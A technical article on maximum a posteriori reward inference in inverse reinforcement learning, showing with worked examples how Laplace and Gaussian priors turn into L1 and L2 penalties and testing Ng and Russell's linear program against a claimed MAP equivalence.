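# Maximum a posteriori reward inference in inverse reinforcement learning with Laplace and Gaussian priors

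## The problem of inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that works out what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number attached to each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. In their survey, Arora and Doshi (2018) describe it as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, which spares people from having to specify the reward by hand.

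Writing down a reward by hand can be hard. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, which most people can demonstrate, though few could write down how to trade off everything that matters on the road. Behaviour, however, usually fits infinitely many rewards. Any reward that leads to good driving is enough for copying the driver, but finding out what the driver cares about requires the right one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress how much more demanding this second use is.

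Stuart Russell posed the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for it. They identified the fact that many rewards can fit the same behaviour as a key issue, and proposed heuristics for choosing one. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced the Bayesian version in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They started with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards before any behaviour is observed, and used the behaviour to update it to a posterior. The reward with the highest posterior density is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. It depends on both the prior and the behaviour, and knowing what behaviour alone can determine makes it easier to judge how much each matters.

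### Markov decision processes

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action.

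Because of the discount factor, a reward t steps away counts only γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected discounted total for an agent that starts in s and follows π:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The Q-function is the same total for an agent that takes some action a first, whatever π prescribes, and follows π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

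A finite MDP always has at least one optimal policy, which achieves the highest possible value in every state at once. Its Q-function, Q\*, is the only solution of the Bellman equation

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q\*(s′, a′),

and a policy is optimal exactly when every action it takes has the highest Q\* available in that state.

In the inverse problem, the observer knows the states, the actions and, in the simplest case, T and γ, but not r. Skalse and Abate find that even a mild error in the assumed T or γ can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

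### How many numbers make up a reward

The number of unknowns depends on which variables determine the reward. Ramachandran and Amir use one reward per state, arguing that IRL data typically carry little information about the value of actions and that a richer reward would risk overfitting. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use one reward per state-action pair. Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state too. Averaging such a reward over next states gives an equivalent reward for each state-action pair, but the two may no longer be equivalent if the transition function T changes.

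In a large world even one number per state is too many to learn from a few demonstrations. The common remedy is a reward linear in features,

r(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(s, a),

where each φᵢ is a known description of the situation and only the weights wᵢ are unknown. One of Choi and Kim's test worlds is a 24 × 24 board of squares. A reward per state would have 576 entries there, and a reward per state-action pair, with four directions of movement, 2,304. They cut the board into 36 square regions and used one indicator feature for each, which leaves 36 weights. In each case the unknowns form a list, the reward vector, and when the reward is linear in features the list of weights takes its place.

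### The two-state world

A two-state example shows the difficulty. In each state, A or B, an agent can stay or move to the other state, and both actions always succeed. The discount factor is 0.5, so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. An observer sees the agent move from A to B and then stay in B.

Three rewards, each with one entry per state-action pair, account for this behaviour. The residence reward is 1 for every step that starts in B, whatever the agent does. The crossing reward is 1 for moving into B and −1 for moving out. The staying reward is 1 only for the action of staying in B.

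| Reward | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Q\* in A (stay, move) | Q\* in B (stay, move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 1 | 2, 1.5 |
| Crossing | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5, 1 | 0, −0.5 |
| Staying | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 1 | 2, 0.5 |

In the first row, staying in B forever is worth 2. An agent in A that moves at once gets 0 now and half of 2 later, for a total of 1. Waiting a step in A first halves that total. Moving from B to A and straight back is worth 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5, less than the 2 from staying in B. Under all three rewards, the best plan is to go to B and stay there.

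The two rewards describe the agent quite differently, though. Suppose we add a third state C, reachable from B, where the agent receives no reward. An agent with the residence reward would lose reward by moving to C, but an agent with the crossing reward has already received its 1 and has no reason to avoid C if moving there carries no penalty.

Ramachandran and Amir make the same point with a four-state world. The agent keeps taking an action that leads from state s₁ to s₁, s₂ or s₃ with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward at any one of these three states would reasonably explain the agent's behaviour.

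### Two models of choice, and the likelihood

To get from behaviour to reward, the observer needs an assumption about how the agent turns one into the other. Write the observed behaviour as D, a list of state-action pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ). The likelihood P(D | r) is the probability of the observed actions if the reward is r. (The world's own randomness also affects what the observer sees, but T does not depend on r, so its contribution cancels when one compares rewards.)

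The older assumption, which Ng and Russell made, is that the agent always acts optimally. The likelihood is then all or nothing:

P(D | r) = 1 if every aₜ maximises Q\*(sₜ, ·), and 0 otherwise.

Strictly, a probability model also needs a rule for ties between equally good actions, which this short form omits. More seriously, a single mistake by the agent rules out the true reward.

The alternative is the softmax choice model, in which better actions are merely more likely:

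P(a | s, r) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(βQ\*(s, a′))

The number β > 0 measures the agent's consistency. Near 0 the agent picks almost at random, and as β grows it comes ever closer to acting optimally. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent's policy does not change over time, so the probabilities of separate steps multiply:

P(D | r) = Πₜ P(aₜ | sₜ, r)

Their paper replaces the denominators with a single normalising constant. Choi and Kim write them out, which is safer because the denominators depend on r. If one treats them as fixed, adding 1 to every reward appears to make any behaviour more probable, when in fact the probability stays the same.

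A second version of the softmax model replaces Q\* with a "soft" Q-function. The agent in this version values randomness in its own actions as well as reward, and the smooth expression (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ) replaces the maximum in its Bellman equation. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe both versions and prove that they leave exactly the same things about the reward undetermined. The numbers for the two-state world below use Q\*.

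Only differences in Q\* within a state affect the softmax probabilities. The residence and crossing rewards both give the better action a lead of 0.5 in each state, so an observer could not tell them apart from any amount of softmax behaviour. The staying reward gives the same lead in A but a lead of 1.5 in B. With β = 1, an agent in B stays 62% of the time under the first two rewards and 82% of the time under the third. The observer can therefore use a softmax agent's mistakes to distinguish the staying reward from the other two, but could not distinguish any of the three if the agent never made mistakes.

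### Maximum likelihood

The maximum likelihood estimate is the reward that makes the observed behaviour most probable:

r̂ = argmax_r P(D | r)

If we assume the agent is optimal, maximum likelihood can't choose among the rewards that fit its behaviour, because they all have likelihood 1. In the two-state world, with one reward per state, we learn from the data only that r(B) ≥ r(A).

The softmax likelihood does distinguish between rewards, but not always helpfully. For the three-step record "move, stay, stay", starting in A, with β = 1, the zero reward gives a probability of 0.125, since it makes both actions equally likely at each step. The residence and crossing rewards each give 0.24, and the staying reward gives 0.42. Multiplying the residence reward by ten raises its likelihood to 0.98, and multiplying it by a hundred brings the likelihood even closer to 1, though it never reaches 1.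 Because the record contains no mistakes, scaling up this reward always improves the fit, so no finite reward is the maximum likelihood estimate. With a longer record that included some mistakes in both states, the observer could estimate the two leads in Q\*, but these would not be enough to determine the four unknown rewards.

### What behaviour leaves open

The crudest ambiguity is the zero reward. If r = 0 everywhere, then

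Q\*(s, a) = 0 for every s and a,

so all actions tie and every policy is optimal. An observer who assumes an optimal agent can never exclude the possibility that the agent wants nothing. Under the softmax model the zero reward is a real hypothesis with a testable consequence: the agent should act uniformly at random.

Rescaling is next. For any positive c,

Q\*_{cr}(s, a) = c Q\*_r(s, a),

and since multiplying by c keeps the ranking of actions, it keeps the optimal policies. The softmax agent's behaviour does change, because the leads grow or shrink. But an agent with reward cr and consistency β behaves exactly like one with reward r and consistency cβ, so the observer learns the scale of the reward only by knowing β beforehand. For human demonstrators it is hard to see where that knowledge would come from.

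Adding a constant k to every reward raises every discounted total by the same amount:

Q\*_{r+k}(s, a) = Q\*_r(s, a) + k/(1 − γ)

Neither kind of agent behaves any differently as a result. Subtract 1 from the residence reward and it becomes a charge of 1 for each step that starts in A, so an agent drawn to B and an agent fleeing A look the same. (This relies on the process never ending. Where an agent can finish early, a constant paid at every step is a reason to linger.)

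Potential shaping is the general form of this. Choose any function Φ of states, its "potential", and replace the reward by

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Every move then earns the discounted potential of the state it reaches and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Along any path from s, each intermediate potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus at the same discount, and what remains is −Φ(s), whatever the agent does. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the proof in a few lines: subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, rearrange, and the result is the Bellman equation for r′, with the solution

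Q\*_{r′}(s, a) = Q\*_r(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every action in a given state loses the same amount of value, so the optimal and softmax agents both behave as before. In the two-state world, setting Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2 turns the residence reward into the crossing reward. A constant potential adds a constant to the reward.

The result comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, who wanted to give learning agents helpful hints without changing the task. Careless hints do change it. Klassen quotes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a bicycle-riding agent was rewarded for driving towards its goal but was not penalised for driving away, and it ended up circling the start at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Potentials rule out such loops. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that apart from positive rescaling, any other change to the reward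 may change which policy is optimal unless one assumes more about the world. In a single known world, more changes are safe. For example, no combination of rescaling and shaping turns the staying reward into the residence reward, yet the same policy is optimal for both.

Limiting the reward to one number per state removes some of this freedom. In the two-state world, the only shaping it still allows is adding a constant to every state's reward. But this restriction is the observer's assumption, and the agent's behaviour gives no evidence for it.

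### Measuring the size of a reward

Rewards that behaviour cannot separate may still differ in size, and there is more than one way to measure that. For a reward vector with entries r₁, …, r_d, the L1 norm adds up the absolute entries, and the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length:

‖r‖₁ = Σᵢ |rᵢ|  and  ‖r‖₂ = √(Σᵢ rᵢ²)

The residence and crossing rewards both have an L1 norm of 2 and an L2 norm of about 1.41, while both norms of the staying reward are 1. Averaging the residence and crossing rewards entry by entry gives (0, ½, ½, 0), which assigns ½ to any action that ends in B. This average produces the same softmax behaviour as the residence and crossing rewards, but its L1 norm is 1 and its L2 norm is about 0.71, half of theirs.

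## How a prior on the reward becomes an L1 or L2 penalty

The L1 and L2 norms in reward inference come from the prior. If the prior makes large rewards improbable, the most probable reward is a compromise between fitting the behaviour and being small. The shape of the prior determines which norm measures the reward's size.

### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Bayes' rule gives the posterior density of a reward vector r after the observer has seen behaviour D:

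P(r | D) = P(D | r) P(r) / P(D)

Work on Bayesian IRL from Ramachandran and Amir to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from this rule. The MAP estimate is the r that maximises the left-hand side. Since the logarithm is an increasing function, taking logarithms leaves the maximum where it was:

log P(r | D) = log P(D | r) + log P(r) − log P(D)

The last term, the overall probability of the behaviour, is hard to compute. But it does not contain r, so it raises or lowers the whole curve without moving the peak. Dropping it leaves the expression that Choi and Kim maximise:

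r_MAP = argmax_r [log P(D | r) + log P(r)]

What remains is to write out log P(r). A Laplace prior with scale b gives each of the d entries an independent density exp(−|rᵢ|/b)/(2b). Independent densities multiply, so their logarithms add:

log P(r) = −‖r‖₁/b − d log(2b)

A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance σ² gives each entry the density exp(−rᵢ²/(2σ²))/√(2πσ²), and so

log P(r) = −‖r‖₂²/(2σ²) − (d/2) log(2πσ²)

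The final term in each line is again free of r and drops out. (It has to stay if the observer is estimating b or σ along with the reward, because then it varies.) The two MAP estimates are

Laplace: r_MAP = argmax_r [log P(D | r) − ‖r‖₁/b]

Gaussian: r_MAP = argmax_r [log P(D | r) − ‖r‖₂²/(2σ²)]

These steps don't require the likelihood to be a softmax. In linear regression, the Laplace prior gives the lasso and the Gaussian prior gives ridge regression. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, write the ridge penalty as ½λ‖β‖₂², where β is the vector of regression coefficients, and point out that λ is then the precision of the prior, 1/σ².

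Ramachandran and Amir print their Laplace density as exp(−|r|/(2σ))/(2σ), which integrates to 2 instead of 1. This doesn't change the MAP estimate, because the extra factor of 2 for each state doesn't depend on r. But anyone reproducing their prior has to decide whether the exponent or the normalising constant is wrong. If the exponent is right, b equals 2σ. If they meant exp(−|r|/σ)/(2σ), b equals σ and the penalty is twice as strong. Donner and Opper (2017), in *Inverse Ising problem in continuous time*, infer network connections rather than rewards. They use the correctly normalised form (λ/2) exp(−λ|J|), where λ is 1/b, and state the same equivalence with L1-penalised maximum likelihood.

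### Uniform priors

A uniform prior assigns the same density to every reward within some bounds. Its logarithm is constant within them, so it adds no penalty, and the MAP estimate equals the maximum likelihood estimate if that estimate lies within the bounds. Otherwise, the MAP estimate generally lies on the boundary, and its size depends on the observer's choice of bounds.

Ramachandran and Amir also allow a uniform prior with no bounds, P(r) = 1 everywhere. This prior is improper because its integral is infinite. The MAP estimate under it is always the maximum likelihood estimate and has the same difficulties. Arora and Doshi note that MLIRL, which maximises the likelihood without a prior, is still affected by the ambiguity of the reward. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2014) puts uniform priors on both the reward weights and the consistency β, and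 reports that β can then take any positive value. An exponential prior on β and a Dirichlet prior on the reward, which should discourage overfitting and favour sparse rewards, made the optimisation difficult and brought no improvement in preliminary experiments.

### Ten choices between two options

The effect of each penalty is easiest to see with a single unknown. Suppose an agent chooses ten times between two options. Option 1 has reward w, option 2 has reward 0, nothing follows from either choice, and β = 1. The softmax model gives option 1 the probability

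p(w) = e^w / (e^w + 1)

If the agent picks option 1 in k of n choices, the log-likelihood is kw − n log(1 + e^w), and its slope is

k − n p(w),

the number of times the agent picked option 1 minus the number the model expects. Maximum likelihood sets this slope to zero. With 8 of 10 choices for option 1, that means p(w) = 0.8 and w = log 4 = 1.39.

A penalty stops the climb earlier, at the point where the slope of the log-likelihood has fallen to the slope of the penalty. For positive w, the conditions are

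Laplace: k − n p(w) = 1/b

Gaussian: k − n p(w) = w/σ²

With b = 1, the Laplace condition becomes p(w) = 0.7, so w = log(7/3) = 0.85. Maximum likelihood would give the same estimate if the agent had picked option 1 seven times instead of eight. The Gaussian condition has no simple closed-form solution, but solving it numerically with σ = 1 gives w = 0.90.

Now suppose the agent picks option 1 all ten times. The likelihood is highest at p(w) = 1, which no finite w achieves, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. The estimate is w = log 9 = 2.20 with the Laplace prior, where p(w) = 0.9, and w = 1.63 with the Gaussian prior.

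The Gaussian estimate is the larger of the two at 8 of 10 and the smaller at 10 of 10. The reason is that the Laplace prior pulls towards zero with the same force, 1/b, however large w is, while the Gaussian pull grows in proportion to w. With b = σ = 1 the two are equally strong at w = 1. A Laplace prior is therefore more lenient with a large reward that the data strongly support, and harsher with a small one. (If the choices are close enough to an even split, it makes the estimate exactly zero.)

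### Why consistent behaviour sends rewards to infinity

The likelihood of ten choices for option 1 is p(w)¹⁰, which is 0.28 at w = 2, 0.94 at w = 5 and 0.9995 at w = 10. Every increase in w improves the fit, so no finite w maximizes the likelihood.

The same thing happens in sequential problems whenever some reward makes every observed action strictly the best in its state, as the residence reward did in the two-state world.

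With one reward per state-action pair, an agent does not even have to be consistent for this to happen. In that case any table of Q\* values is possible: choose the values freely, and

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

is a reward that produces them. Maximum likelihood can therefore fit the choices in each state separately. If there is any action that the agent never took in a state it visited, pushing the value of that action towards minus infinity always improves the fit. So a finite estimate exists only if the agent tried every available action in every state it visited. One state with a single visit is enough to break this condition, and I would expect almost any real set of demonstrations to contain one.

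Statisticians have long known this problem from logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, which has the same form as the ten-choice example. They call it separation when some combination of the inputs perfectly splits the yeses from the noes. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) cites a 1984 proof by Albert and Anderson that separation is necessary and sufficient for at least one entry of the maximum likelihood estimate to be infinite. Separation is easy to overlook because software stops once the likelihood is nearly flat and prints its current estimate. In an example from *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026), the program printed a coefficient of 15.98 with a standard error of 602.91.

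An infinite estimate of w is poor evidence that the agent would never choose differently. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) makes the general point about separation that the likelihood can keep increasing along a direction about which the data contain little information. An agent that picks option 1 with probability 0.95 has a w of only 2.94, yet it will pick option 1 ten times out of ten with probability 0.60.

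A Laplace or Gaussian prior always keeps the estimate finite under the softmax model, and a comparison with the zero reward shows why. If each state has m actions, the zero reward makes each observed action equally likely, so its log-likelihood is −n log m, and it pays no penalty. No reward can have a log-likelihood above 0. A reward whose penalty exceeds n log m therefore scores worse than the zero reward and cannot be the MAP estimate. This gives

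‖r_MAP‖₁ ≤ b n log m  and  ‖r_MAP‖₂² ≤ 2σ² n log m

for the Laplace and Gaussian priors respectively. In the ten-choice example the limits on w are 6.93 and 3.72, comfortably above the actual estimates. The argument does not guarantee that the highest peak is the only one. In sequential problems the posterior can have several, and Choi and Kim's gradient method may stop at a lower one.

A prior can keep a coefficient estimate finite while barely changing estimates that were already reasonable. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2009) models the Republican vote in a series of US presidential elections. None of the Black respondents in the 1964 data supported Barry Goldwater, so the maximum likelihood coefficient for race that year is minus infinity. Normal, t and Cauchy priors with a scale of 2.5 all gave reasonable values for 1964 and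 left the other years essentially unchanged.

### Prior width, penalty strength and the amount of data

A narrower prior means a stronger penalty. Halving b doubles the weight on the L1 norm, which is 1/b, while halving σ quadruples the weight on the squared L2 norm, which is 1/(2σ²). Equal values of b and σ do not give equally wide priors, because the standard deviation of a Laplace distribution is √2 b. A Laplace prior with b = 0.71 has the same standard deviation as a Gaussian with σ = 1. Using this value of b lowers the Laplace estimates in the ten-choice example from 0.85 to 0.66 and from 2.20 to 1.80.

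The effect of the prior's width also depends on β. Under maximum likelihood, changing β only rescales the estimated reward. But with a Gaussian prior of σ = 1 and 8 of 10 choices for option 1, doubling β lowers w from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises the predicted probability of option 1 from 71% to 77%. When β is larger, a smaller reward explains the same behaviour, so the penalty is smaller.

The log-likelihood is a sum over n observations, whereas the penalty appears once. Dividing the whole objective by n shows the balance for each observation:

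(1/n) Σₜ log P(aₜ | sₜ, r) − ‖r‖₁/(nb)

The Gaussian penalty becomes ‖r‖₂²/(2nσ²) in the same way. For a fixed prior, then, the weight of the penalty per observation falls as 1/n:

| Choices for option 1 | Maximum likelihood | Gaussian, σ = 1 | Laplace, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 80 of 100 | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 1.63 | 2.20 |
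| 100 of 100 | infinite | 3.36 | 4.60 |

All three estimates converge if the agent sometimes picks option 2. If it never does, the penalised estimates keep growing, but slowly. With b = 1, for example, the Laplace estimate is log(n − 1). More data reduces the prior's influence only where behaviour carries information about the reward.

The factor 1/n is easy to omit in code. A program that minimises the average loss per observation with a fixed penalty weight uses a prior that narrows as the sample grows. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) writes such a prior explicitly, with the sample size in the exponent, so that doubling the data halves the prior variance. Such a prior may well predict good settings for a regression, but it's an odd description of what someone believed before seeing the data.

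### Priors with other means, and correlated priors

An observer may have reason to expect a reward other than zero. Choi and Kim, for instance, use a five-state example in which the prior means for the two unknown rewards are 0.1 and 1. Giving the Gaussian prior a mean vector μ changes the penalty to

‖r − μ‖₂²/(2σ²),

and the Laplace penalty becomes ‖r − μ‖₁/b if its centre moves to μ. The estimate now moves towards μ, which can make it larger than the maximum likelihood estimate, as Langseth and colleagues point out for regression. In the ten-choice example, the condition for a Gaussian prior with mean μ is

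k + μ/σ² − n p(w) = w/σ²

A prior mean of μ has the same effect on the estimate as switching μ/σ² choices from option 2 to option 1. With μ = 2, σ = 1 and option 1 chosen 8 times out of 10, the estimate is 1.63, the same as when option 1 is chosen all 10 times and the prior mean is zero.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, use this idea for robots that learn from people's preferences between pairs of short behaviour clips. They start from an existing reward, such as an engineer's best guess, and learn a correction to it. A Gaussian prior centred on the starting reward gives a squared penalty on the correction. In practice, they replace this penalty with a function that keeps the correction between −1 and 1, which is closer to a bounded uniform prior.

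Entries of the reward may also be related. Two neighbouring squares on a board probably have similar rewards, and a Gaussian prior can express this with a covariance matrix Σ, whose off-diagonal entries describe how the rewards vary together. The penalty is then a weighted quadratic form:

½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) uses this penalty for a vector of state rewards, with μ as the observer's prior belief and Σ as the confidence in it. If Σ is σ² times the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the ordinary L2 penalty. If Σ is diagonal with unequal entries, each reward has its own penalty weight.

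For two rewards with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, it works out as

(r₁² − 2ρr₁r₂ + r₂²) / (2(1 − ρ²))

Without correlation, the reward vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a penalty of 1. With ρ = 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.56 for (1, 1) and rises to 5 for (1, −1). Both vectors have the same L2 norm, but the correlated prior strongly favours (1, 1), where the two rewards are equal.

### The equivalence holds at one point

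Penalised likelihood and MAP estimation give the same reward vector, the one at the peak of the posterior. This single vector does not describe the rest of the posterior distribution.

Two priors can give the same posterior peak but different uncertainty about the reward. If 8 of 10 choices favor the same option, a Laplace prior with b = 1 and a Gaussian prior with σ = 0.92 both give w = 0.85. Approximating each posterior by a bell curve with the same curvature at the peak gives a standard deviation of 0.69 for the Laplace prior and 0.55 for the Gaussian. The Laplace prior leaves more uncertainty because its penalty is linear away from zero, so it shifts the peak without adding curvature there.

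The gap can be large when there are many unknowns. Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2014), in *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, study a problem with n coefficients and one noisy measurement of each. With a suitably strong L1 penalty, the lasso recovers a sparse set of coefficients at close to the best possible rate. They prove that the full posterior under the same Laplace prior does much worse. When all the true coefficients are zero, almost none of its probability lies within a distance of order √(n/log n) of the truth. Each coefficient can differ only slightly from zero, but n small deviations add up to a large distance. They conclude that this posterior is useless for measuring uncertainty. Their theorem concerns regression, but in IRL too, a good penalised estimate does not guarantee that the posterior around it is reliable.

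Someone can also use an L1 penalty without believing in a Laplace prior. *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013) argues that the MAP reading of penalised regression can mislead, because the same estimate may be the posterior mean under a quite different prior. *Bayesian l₀-regularized Least Squares* (2017) shows how to construct the penalty that reproduces a given posterior mean. Whether the peak or the mean better summarises a posterior over rewards is a separate dispute.

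### Penalties on the policy

The phrase "regularised inverse reinforcement learning" usually refers to something else. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a penalty Ω on the agent's policy, so that the agent maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − Ω(π(· | sₜ)))]

A common choice for Ω is negative entropy, which leads to the soft Q-function. This is an assumption about how the agent chooses actions, so it belongs to the likelihood. An L1 or L2 penalty on the reward comes from the prior, and an observer can use both.

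The policy penalty does solve one problem. It gives every reward a single optimal policy, so a constant reward no longer explains all behaviour. But potential shaping still leaves many rewards that fit, as Jeon and colleagues show, and the size of the reward remains unrestricted. For the entropy penalty with weight 1, one of their solutions is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s),

where π is the demonstrator's policy. If the agent picks option 1 in 8 of 10 choices and the observer takes those frequencies as its policy, the two rewards are log 0.8 and log 0.2. They differ by 1.39, the maximum likelihood estimate. With 10 of 10, the reward for option 2 is log 0, which is minus infinity.

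## Priors when demonstrations are assumed optimal

If the agent always acts optimally, each reward has a likelihood of 0 or 1. The demonstrations can therefore only rule rewards out, and the prior determines which of the remaining rewards is the MAP estimate.

With a Laplace or Gaussian prior centred on zero, the MAP estimate is zero whatever the agent does, because every behaviour is optimal under the zero reward and both priors have their highest density there. A wider prior or more data doesn't change this. An observer who assumes the agent is optimal therefore needs some other reason to prefer a nonzero reward.

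### Ng and Russell's linear program

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell look for the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. In the simplest version, the observer knows T, γ and the agent's action π(s) in every state, and infers one reward per state.

The value of the observed policy is linear in the reward. If T_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under π, then V^π = r + γT_πV^π, and so

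V^π = (I − γT_π)⁻¹ r

Because the reward depends only on the state, two actions taken in the same state differ only in where they lead. The margin of the observed action over another action a is the difference in the expected value of the next state:

m(s, a) = Σ_s′ [T(s′ | s, π(s)) − T(s′ | s, a)] V^π(s′)

The observed policy is optimal exactly when no margin is negative. The difference in Q-value between the observed action and an alternative is γ times the margin, because the value of the next state is discounted by one step.

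Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the whole program. In the notation used here, it is to choose r to maximise

Σ_s min_{a≠π(s)} m(s, a) − λ‖r‖₁

subject to

m(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and every action a ≠ π(s), and

|r(s)| ≤ R_max for every state s.

The first constraint keeps only the rewards that fit the demonstrations. The sum then favours rewards under which the observed action beats the next-best action by a wide margin in each state, so the zero reward scores poorly on this term because its margins are all zero. The L1 penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that without the bound R_max the objective has no maximum, because doubling the reward doubles every margin. Their version adds up the margins over all the other actions instead of taking the smallest. With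 more than two actions this is a different criterion, because a reward can score well by making a terrible action even worse while the next-best action remains almost as good as the observed one.

The minimum and the absolute values can be replaced with helper variables and linear constraints, which is a standard trick. For each state, one variable replaces the minimum and must be no larger than any of the state's margins. Another replaces the absolute value and must be at least r(s) and at least −r(s). The problem is then a linear program, which ordinary software can solve even with many states.

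### The jump to zero

In the two-state world, write x for the reward in A and y for the reward in B. The agent moves from A to B and stays there, so V^π(A) = x + y and V^π(B) = 2y. In either state the observed action leads to B and the alternative leads to A, so both margins are 2y − (x + y) = y − x. With R_max = 1 the program is to maximise

2(y − x) − λ(|x| + |y|), with y ≥ x and both entries between −1 and 1.

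Raising y or lowering x from 0 gains 2 − λ per unit. If λ is below 2, both entries reach their bounds, so the answer is (−1, 1), with a total of 4 − 2λ. If λ is above 2, the answer is (0, 0). If λ is exactly 2, every reward with x ≤ 0 ≤ y ties.

This jump occurs in other problems too, because doubling the reward doubles both the margins and the penalty, and therefore the objective. If any fitting reward has a positive score, enlarging it raises the score until one of its entries reaches the bound R_max. Once λ is too large for any reward to have a positive score, the zero reward is best. Raising λ therefore doesn't shrink the reward gradually, whereas reducing the scale b of a Laplace prior did in the ten-choice example. R_max sets the size of the reward, although λ affects which entries are nonzero.

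The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the estimated reward as becoming simpler when λ increases. A slightly larger world shows this happening. Suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and the agent goes to C from anywhere and stays there. The only alternatives are to stay put in A or in B, or to go from C to A. The margins add up to

3r(C) − 2r(A) − r(B),

for any value of γ, and each entry survives as long as its coefficient exceeds λ in absolute value:

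| λ | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| between 1 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| between 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ between 2 and 3, the program gives perhaps the most natural explanation of the behaviour, that the agent is rewarded for being in C. When λ exceeds 3, the inferred reward is zero everywhere. In the two-state world the coefficients are −2 and 2, so both reward entries become zero at the same λ, and no value of λ gives a reward to B alone.

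### Testing the equivalence with a Laplace prior

The L1 penalty in Ng and Russell's algorithm suggests a Laplace prior. Ramachandran and Amir claim in their Theorem 2 that if the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, the algorithm returns the MAP estimate for their model with a Laplace prior. They omit the proof, and their experiments don't test the theorem, since they compare the algorithm with Bayesian IRL under a uniform prior.

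The two-state world is small enough to check the theorem by hand. A fully specified policy amounts to one observation per state, here moving in A and staying in B. The check still requires choosing a likelihood, because the theorem refers to a posterior in which Ramachandran and Amir treat the softmax denominators as a constant.

As printed, with the consistency parameter set to 1, the log-posterior is the sum of Q\* over the observed actions minus ‖r‖₁/b. When y ≥ x, that sum is (x + y) + 2y = x + 3y, which increases with the reward in each state and does not include the margins. With both entries between −1 and 1, the MAP estimate is (1, 1) if 1/b is below 1, a constant reward that makes every policy optimal. The estimate is (0, 1) for 1/b between 1 and 3, and zero above 3. No value of b gives the program's answer of (−1, 1).

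Restoring the denominators gives a proper softmax likelihood. The lead in Q\* is (y − x)/2 in each state, so with β = 1 the log-posterior is, up to a constant,

−2 log(1 + exp(−(y − x)/2)) − (|x| + |y|)/b

The first term flattens out as the gap y − x grows, whereas the program's margin term keeps rising at the same rate. Setting the slopes equal gives

y − x = 2 log(b − 1) for b > 2,

and zero for smaller b. At b = 3 the gap is 1.39. The estimate therefore shrinks smoothly to zero, with no jump, and for intermediate values of b a whole range of rewards with the same gap ties for the highest posterior. Only when b is above 3.72 does the gap reach 2, the most the bounds allow, and there the softmax MAP estimate and the program agree on (−1, 1).

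The policy in the theorem is optimal, so one could also try a likelihood that is 1 for rewards under which the policy is optimal and 0 for all others. But with a Laplace prior centered at zero, the MAP estimate is then the zero reward, because every policy is optimal under it.

| Objective | Estimate as the penalty grows |
|---|---|
| Linear program | (−1, 1), then (0, 0) |
| Posterior as printed, constant denominators | (1, 1), then (0, 1), then (0, 0) |
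| Softmax with its denominators | (−1, 1), then ties with a shrinking gap, then (0, 0) |
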